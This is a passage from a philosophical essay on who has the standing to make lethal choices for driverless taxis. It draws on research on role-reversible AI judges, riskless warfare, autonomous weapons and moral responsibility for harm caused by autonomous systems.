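The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers whenever a careless human was also involved. They found no difference between human and machine drivers in a further study of 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Results about obvious mistakes may therefore have little bearing on a real dilemma like the bend.

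Another result bears more directly on D. When a fully driverless car failed to swerve and killed a pedestrian, people gave its passenger an average rating of 33, although she had no control over the car, and gave the car or its manufacturer 76. Awad and colleagues suggest that people see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting in. If that is right, people already hold the passenger slightly responsible, but they hold the company that built the car mainly responsible.

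### A decision for the public

If the manufacturer has the most control and the passenger has a personal interest in the result, perhaps neither should decide. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the public must decide whom the cars will save, after a broad debate. Hölzer (2025) reviews their proposal in *Enter Technico* and adds an engineer's objections.

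Paulo and Kirchmair adapt a method by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane instead of relying on a simple vote. Researchers first have to screen public preferences for bias. A policy then has more support the more closely it matches those preferences and the better it fits serious moral theories. If the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

Their treatment of age shows how this works. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million responses, found a strong preference for saving the young, but it forced people to choose between young and old. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered equal treatment as an option in a smaller study, 61.1% of participants chose it. Moral theories also disagree, since a Kantian would ignore age, while a utilitarian might favour people with more years to live. The human right to equality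 settles the disagreement, so the car should ignore age.

Hölzer welcomes the approach but finds the method incomplete. It leaves open how much weight public preferences should have against moral theory, and human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the rest to choose. D illustrates his point. Paulo and Kirchmair want cars to reduce risk, which favours swerving, but also to interfere as little as possible, which favours braking. Both policies ignore age, sex and status, so the right to equality does not favour either.

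Hölzer also questions how Paulo and Kirchmair read an important study. They cite Bigman and Gray for the claim that 81.6% of people still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, and that only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data the other way round, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses much of its evidence that the public wants cars to save the larger group. Some evidence would remain, since Krügel and Uhl's participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. Still, a method that relies on public opinion has a serious problem if changing the available answers can reverse what the public seems to want.

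Hölzer himself proposes that cars should brake by default. A car cannot reliably tell people's ages, and sometimes cannot even tell how many people are in front of it. If it swerves, it may lose grip, roll over or hit someone its sensors missed, whereas braking adds fewer unknown dangers. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate and states that the views are his own. Braking by default would suit a carmaker, since on a bend like this one it protects the people who buy the cars. But his argument is about uncertainty, so it would apply equally to a human driver who could see no better. It has less force on the bend, where the odds are assumed to be known.

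Regulators have already settled part of this question. Hölzer describes a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems that lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation covers cars in which a human must be ready to take over, but its conditions are easy to apply to D. If swerving must be at least as safe as braking for each person, the taxi must brake, because swerving raises its passenger's risk from zero to 8%. If it must only be as safe for everyone taken together, the taxi may swerve, because swerving causes 0.08 expected deaths and braking causes 0.10. Whoever interprets the safety condition therefore decides between the passenger and the pedestrian for every car that follows the regulation.

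## Whether a decider who risks nothing has the standing to decide

An official who interprets the United Nations condition on swerving is in no danger when she does so, but she walks to work, and she may one day be the pedestrian whom a car endangers because of her interpretation. A driving system will never face that risk. Some people think that this deprives it of *standing* to make certain decisions. On their view, it would be the wrong decider even if it chose well, just as a neighbour who correctly works out that a man deserves a fine has no right to collect it.

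### Jurors who could have been in the dock

The best-developed argument of this kind comes from criminal law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call a decision *role-reversible* if the decider and the person affected could each have been in the other's place. They defend human judgment without claiming that humans reach better verdicts. People do catch some errors that machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect that advantage to fade as the technology improves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

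1. In a democracy citizens rule themselves, so a court's judgment should be something that citizens do to one another, not something that a higher power does to them.
2. A judgment has this character only if those who make it are open to the same kind of judgment.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or undergo punishment as a human being does.
4. So a machine's verdict on a citizen is not an act of self-rule, however accurate it is.
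5. So there is a reason to leave such verdicts to people, even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson on what each side should be able to say. The juror should be able to say that "we" chose to impose these rules on ourselves, and somebody else happens to be answering to them today. The accused should be able to say that "we" carry out this process ourselves, and somebody else happens to be doing it today. Neither statement would be true if a machine gave the verdict.

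Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also expect jurors to take a trial more seriously if they know they could have been in the dock. That is a claim about how jurors behave, and a well-designed machine might be just as thorough. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility would be valuable even if it never made a verdict more accurate, so they disagree with anyone who thinks only correctness matters.

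The idea that rulers should live under their own rules is much older. Federalist No. 57, a 1788 essay usually attributed to James Madison, defended the proposed American constitution partly by arguing that any law members of the House of Representatives passed would also bind themselves and their friends. Madison valued this mainly because it would discourage oppressive laws and give the rulers and the people common interests. His argument resembles the case for skin in the game. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson keep his requirement but justify it differently.

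A defender of machine judges could answer step 2 by pointing to the legislature. If citizens vote to let a program decide parking appeals, and any of them might get a ticket, they have imposed the program on themselves. That seems adequate for a parking fine but less so for a prison sentence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value juries partly because jurors respond to a case as human beings rather than as officials, which makes the legal system more responsive to the burdens its judgments impose on people.

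They do not say exactly which decisions need a role-reversible judge, and the criminal jury is only their clearest example. Their argument gives a reason to prefer human judges, but someone who accepts it could still think that a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs that reason. Suppose juries reach the wrong verdict in 5% of trials. Over 10,000 trials, a machine that erred in 4.9% would prevent 10 wrong verdicts, and one that erred in 1% would prevent 400. Someone could keep the jury in the first case and give it up in the second without valuing juries any less. Still, some of the 10 might be innocent people who went to prison because a jury tried them, and it would be hard to persuade them that the benefit of having human judges justified that.

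On this account, a judge need not be human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once the legal system had robot defendants. By the same reasoning, an absolute monarch whom no court could try would lack the standing to judge his subjects.

It is unclear how easily a decider must be able to change places with the person affected in order to have standing. If the law had to apply to her as she is, only foreigners could decide deportation cases, because citizens cannot be deported. If it were enough that she might have been born in the other person's position, the test would exclude almost nobody, since even a monarch might have been born a peasant. A rich judge who fines a man for sleeping in a park falls between these cases, because the law applies to her too but she knows she will never need to sleep there. Role-reversibility is therefore a matter of degree among humans,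 and some human judges have very little of it.

### Whether a machine could serve the same ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, doubts that role-reversibility, a requirement designed for human judges, carries over to machines. He agrees that democracy needs it while humans do the judging, but he thinks it is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Similarly, a rule that cooks must wash their hands exists to keep food clean, and a machine with no hands could keep food clean without following it.

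A human judge who is vain or contemptuous of poor people may restrain herself if she knows that the law binds her too. A program has no vanity to restrain, so if the aim is to prevent abuse, it might work better to publish the program's rules, test it on old cases and let people appeal.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can actively promote freedom and equality, drawing on theories that define these values by the absence of domination and hierarchy. An official with discretion has power over the people who need her approval, and an automated system can remove that discretion. But people still write the software. Pasquale imagines a person who is judged by an avatar and wonders who programmed it and what they were paid. If the programmers answer to nobody, that person may still be under someone else's power, now held by people she cannot see.

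Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply succeeds if role-reversibility is purely a means. But some activities are valuable partly because people do them for one another. Friends who take turns cooking, for example, would lose something if a caterer delivered the same meals. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see judgment in a similar way. However, citizens judging one another in a criminal court often send someone to prison, and it is much less obvious that the prisoner gains anything from having an equal do it.

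Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. They also claim that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that a humane legal system depends on mercy.

Mercy seems to need somebody who could justly impose the whole penalty and decides not to. If a program shortened the sentence of every first offender who was caring for a sick parent, such offenders would come to expect the reduction and could complain if they did not get it, so it would be part of what the law gave them. If the program shortened sentences at random, the defendants who benefited would just be lucky. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" has a motive to show mercy.

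This is a better argument for having a merciful person somewhere in the system than for having one at every trial. A machine could set the sentence, and a human board could have the power to reduce it. Mercy that depends on imagining oneself on trial may also go mostly to defendants who resemble the jurors. Brennan-Marquez seems to have become more cautious. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises his February lecture on how humans and machines should share responsibility in law. It describes mercy as undeserved by definition and "far harder to automate" than justice, which is a weaker claim than saying mercy can never be automated.

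### From the courtroom to the bend

A decider can satisfy role-reversibility without sharing the risk, as jurors do when they decide whether someone else goes to prison. Role-reversibility is easy to confuse with shared exposure because both connect what happens to the decider with what happens to somebody else.

| Decider | Could this decision harm the decider? | Could the decider have been in the affected party's place? |
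|---|---|---|
| A juror | No | Yes |
| The driver in A | Yes, if she swerves | Yes, because she is sometimes a pedestrian |
| The remote driver in F | No | Yes, as a passenger or a pedestrian |
| A king on a galley that slaves row through a storm | Yes | Not under his own laws |
| The driving system in D | No | No |

Role-reversibility, unlike shared exposure, therefore distinguishes F from D. Someone who would trust a remote driver with the choice on the bend, but not a machine with the same record, might give as a reason that the remote driver crosses roads too.

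However, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument concerns judgments on people. A jury that convicts a woman declares in the community's name that she did wrong, and makes her answer for it. A taxi that brakes in lane endangers the pedestrian because of where she is standing, and would endanger anyone else who stood there. Nobody is applying the citizens' rules to her conduct, so it is hard to see how the choice could fail to be self-rule in the way that a machine's verdict does.

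That would change if cars began to assess fault. On Kauppinen's account, a pedestrian who ran into the road for a dare has lost part of her claim to safety. A car that followed this account would have to decide, within about a second and without a hearing, whether she was guilty of recklessness and, if so, give her life less weight, which would raise her risk of death. Even if the car's findings were usually right, role-reversibility offers a good reason not to build it, because it could never be in the pedestrian's position. A human driver who made the same assessment would at least have been a careless pedestrian at some point.

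People also decide in general, before any car reaches the bend, whose safety should come first. Legislators who ride and walk on the same roads will live under that rule, as Madison wanted. Engineers on another continent may not, and being human does not make up for that. If role-reversibility matters for driverless cars at all, it probably matters most when people make this rule. A taxi that carries out the rule does not obviously violate the requirement, provided that the people who made the rule are subject to it.

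### Giving a machine something to lose

Perhaps a machine could acquire a stake of its own. Daus (2021), in *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction*, considers a related possibility, that companion robots and people could be mutually vulnerable. He defines *mutual vulnerability* as a situation in which two or more individuals are vulnerable to the same risk, like the crew of a small boat in a storm. A soldier under fire and a motorist in traffic could both die, but from different causes, so they are not mutually vulnerable. Individuals who share a risk may still face different harms. If a treatment fails, the patient may lose her health and the doctor his career.

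Daus thinks that mutual vulnerability creates trust, because neither party can endanger the other without endangering herself. He finds the same mechanism in Thomas Hobbes, whose all-powerful sovereign makes it dangerous to break a promise. Trust gives people more freedom. Two colleagues who would both suffer if their joint project failed can forgive each other a missed deadline, because each trusts that the other still wants it to succeed. Daus calls this freedom *relational autonomy* and traces it to Hannah Arendt, who thought that freedom exists between people rather than inside each of them.

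Daus cites experiments in which a robot's expressions of vulnerability made people trust it more and, in a team, made them trust one another more. But he argues that such expressions would not be enough to produce relational autonomy, because the robot would also have to notice what a person stood to lose and allow her more freedom accordingly. What she stands to lose depends on details of her life. A successful worker has less to fear from a failed project than a beginner, and someone who disapproves of the project may have nothing to fear. Daus concludes that designing such a robot is unrealistic for now. He recommends giving everyone who receives a companion robot a social worker as well, so that at least one of the relationships is between two vulnerable people.

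A driverless taxi could easily imitate vulnerability with a voice that trembles as it approaches a wet bend, and its passenger might trust it more. Her trust would be mistaken because the taxi doesn't share her risk, whereas the reason to rely on a crewmate in a storm is that he will drown too if the boat sinks.

Engineers could also program the taxi to minimise a penalty score that rises with every crash. This could make it drive more carefully, much as fear does for a human driver, but the taxi would still have nothing to lose unless the score somehow mattered to it. Pasquale makes the same point about punishment, arguing that a robot might frown when a court seized its assets but would feel no dismay at losing them. He also reports a warning from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could use legally responsible robots as "liability shields". The penalty would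 then fall on a machine that could not mind it instead of on the company, which does have something to lose.

The same doubt about punishment appears in debates about military robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection that when such a robot causes harm, there may be nobody it would be appropriate to punish, because neither the programmers, the commanders nor the machine would be morally responsible.

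If a future machine could suffer in a crash, it would have something to lose. But its makers would have created a being that can suffer partly so that it would qualify to make decisions. This resembles paying people to ride in otherwise empty taxis so that pedestrians put someone at risk. It would not be worth doing unless the machine's fear also made the roads safer, and a numerical penalty for crashes might do that without making anything suffer.

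### Killing from safety

A taxi that risks nothing may lack a permission that a driver in danger would have. The clearest dispute over whether safety can remove a permission to harm is about war. In 2002, three years after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which no NATO pilot died in combat, the American legal scholar Paul Kahn published *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. Enemy soldiers are often conscripts who have done nothing to deserve death. Kahn argued that soldiers may kill them anyway because each side is defending itself against the other. In his view, a side that can kill without being in danger is no longer defending itself, so it loses this permission. It must then act more like a police force, which may use force only against people who have done something to warrant it. The paradox is that a state ought to protect its own soldiers, but protecting them more reduces what they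 are permitted to do.

Bradley Strawser drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2010 defence of drones. According to his *principle of unnecessary risk*, someone who orders another person to achieve a good aim should not expose that person to a lethal risk that does nothing to achieve it, as long as the safer method is not unjust and does not make the world worse. An army should therefore use a drone if it would be as effective as a piloted aircraft, just as a police force with a bomb-disposal robot should use it instead of sending an officer.

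Kahn's argument is weak when a pilot is protecting other people. If soldiers are shelling a village, the danger to the villagers justifies stopping them, whether or not the soldiers can hit the aircraft. The argument is more plausible when the target is a conscript asleep in a barracks, far from anyone he could hurt. It is hard to explain why even an infantryman may kill him, and if the explanation is that the two endanger each other, a drone operator may not. A defender of Strawser can reply that the permission depends only on whether the conscript's side is fighting unjustly. But that reply makes mutual danger irrelevant for the infantryman too, and implies that soldiers on the unjust side may not kill their opponents even when their own lives are at risk.

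The pedestrian on the bend is not attacking anybody, so the driver in A cannot claim self-defence against her. The driver can only claim a prerogative to refuse a sacrifice. But both Kahn's argument and this prerogative make a permission depend on the danger to the person who uses it.

Strawser's principle gives a reason not to restore such a permission artificially. Putting a human driver in the taxi in D would turn the case into C, raise the expected deaths from swerving from 0.08 to 0.16, and give the driver a selfish reason to brake. This would endanger the driver without making the pedestrian safer, and it might well make her less safe.

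Some critics worry instead that armies that face no danger will start more wars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, endorses Strawser's reply that this objection would count against any new military advantage. Cannon, steam power and nuclear weapons all gave one side an advantage for a time. The problem is therefore not unique to drones, but it may still be harmful. The worry is about moral hazard, which could be serious even if a soldier's safety had no effect on what he was permitted to do.

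### Acting for the right reasons

Some objections to machines as deciders have nothing to do with danger. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has doubts about role-reversibility, but he still opposes AI judges. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would do so from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs. Making the system liable to prosecution would not answer this objection.

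In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Just war theory traditionally requires a state to have a just cause and to go to war because of it. The three philosophers extended this requirement to the battlefield, so that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons. They argued that machines cannot meet this requirement because machines do not act for reasons at all.

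Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's main example is a sociopathic soldier who joins an army defending its country against invasion, perhaps because he likes following orders. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than he should, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. They think sending him to war would be troubling, and that sending an autonomous weapon is troubling for the same reason. They also think deploying large numbers of sociopaths as a matter of policy would be much worse than having the few who will get into any army.

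The sociopath is in as much danger as his comrades, so the problem with him cannot be that he risks nothing. A drone operator in an office on another continent is safe from the battlefield, but she can hold her fire because she sees a child and cares what happens to it. The remote driver in F can likewise act for the right reasons, but on this view the driving system in D cannot.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They therefore do not call for an absolute ban. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that chose its victims but not to an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. The more sophisticated mine might still be better overall, since it could spare civilians.

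They give two reasons why driverless cars may escape the objection. The cars have a peaceful purpose, and they rarely make lethal choices, whereas a weapon makes such choices as part of its normal operation. But they do not insist on this distinction, and they think it plausible that no autonomous system meets the standard for making life-and-death decisions.

Dombrovszki argues that neither reason justifies treating cars and weapons differently. In a just war, enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so he would count only accidental killings of civilians, and he thinks weapons and cars differ only slightly in that respect. Nobody has said how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, an army fighting a just war uses its weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace sooner. Dombrovszki adds that the chain of command makes commanders responsible, so it may be enough if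 *they* have the right intentions. He also points out that armies want machines without a moral sense because these will follow orders precisely.

The reply about numbers is weak because it leaves out the killings that worry Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whose sociopath kills only legitimate targets. The fact that armies want autonomous weapons doesn't show that they ought to have them, either. But Dombrovszki is right that the distinction between cars and weapons is fragile. If a decider needs the right reasons to choose between a pedestrian and a passenger, it needs them whenever it makes that choice, however rarely a taxi has to. The rarity of such choices makes the objection less important overall, but doesn't answer it.

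In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Garry Young argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. Judged on reasons alone, only ideal troops would be better than the weapon, and the weapon might be preferable even to them once the lives it could save are counted.

A driver who brakes on the bend may be protecting her own life, but she may also do it because she is angry with the pedestrian or thinks he looks homeless. A driverless taxi has no such motives, but if its sensors were worse at detecting people like him, he would be in the same danger even though nobody meant him harm.

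Simpson (2024) calls the argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*. He takes its conclusion to be that autonomous weapons would remain impermissible even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's considered view is weaker, since they allow that the objection can be outweighed. So someone could reject the conclusion Simpson attacks and still think a machine's inability to act for reasons counts against using it.

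### Harm without a duty

The philosopher Linda Eggert has asked whether a person harmed by an autonomous system has been wronged at all. Normally someone violates a right by failing in a duty, as a reckless driver does when she hits a cyclist. A driving system has no duties in the usual sense, because it cannot understand them. In many cases its designers or operators will have failed in their own duties. But a system might act so independently that no human failure explains the harm.

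Eggert finds it unsatisfying to treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, because people have a right not to be killed, and violating that right normally gives rise to claims that bad luck does not, such as compensation from the wrongdoer. It is also hard to see how something with no duties could violate a right, since a falling boulder cannot. Programming the system to behave as if it had duties would not be enough, because it still would not know that it ought to do anything.

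Eggert thinks a responsible agent needs what she calls *moral receptiveness*, which includes noticing what is morally important in a situation, weighing it and caring about getting the decision right. On her view, some decisions should be hard for whoever makes them. She does not claim that this matters in every decision. It may be decisive when a court sentences someone, but it is no reason to have people sort recycling by hand.

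Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and citizens, who already have obligations to the people they decide about, risk degrading those people's dignity and their own if they hand high-stakes decisions to AI. On Susienka's view, this is so even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The claim is easier to accept when a doctor is deciding whether to stop a patient's treatment than when she is reading a scan.

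The driver in A has no time to struggle with the decision on a wet bend, and she may understand only afterwards what she chose. Much of what distinguishes her from the taxi comes later, when she can regret her choice, face the pedestrian's family and answer for it in court. The people who write the taxi's rules have months to think about whose life it should put at risk, and they can do so for the right reasons. If they do that properly, they may give the pedestrian's life more thought than a driver who was worrying about being late for work.
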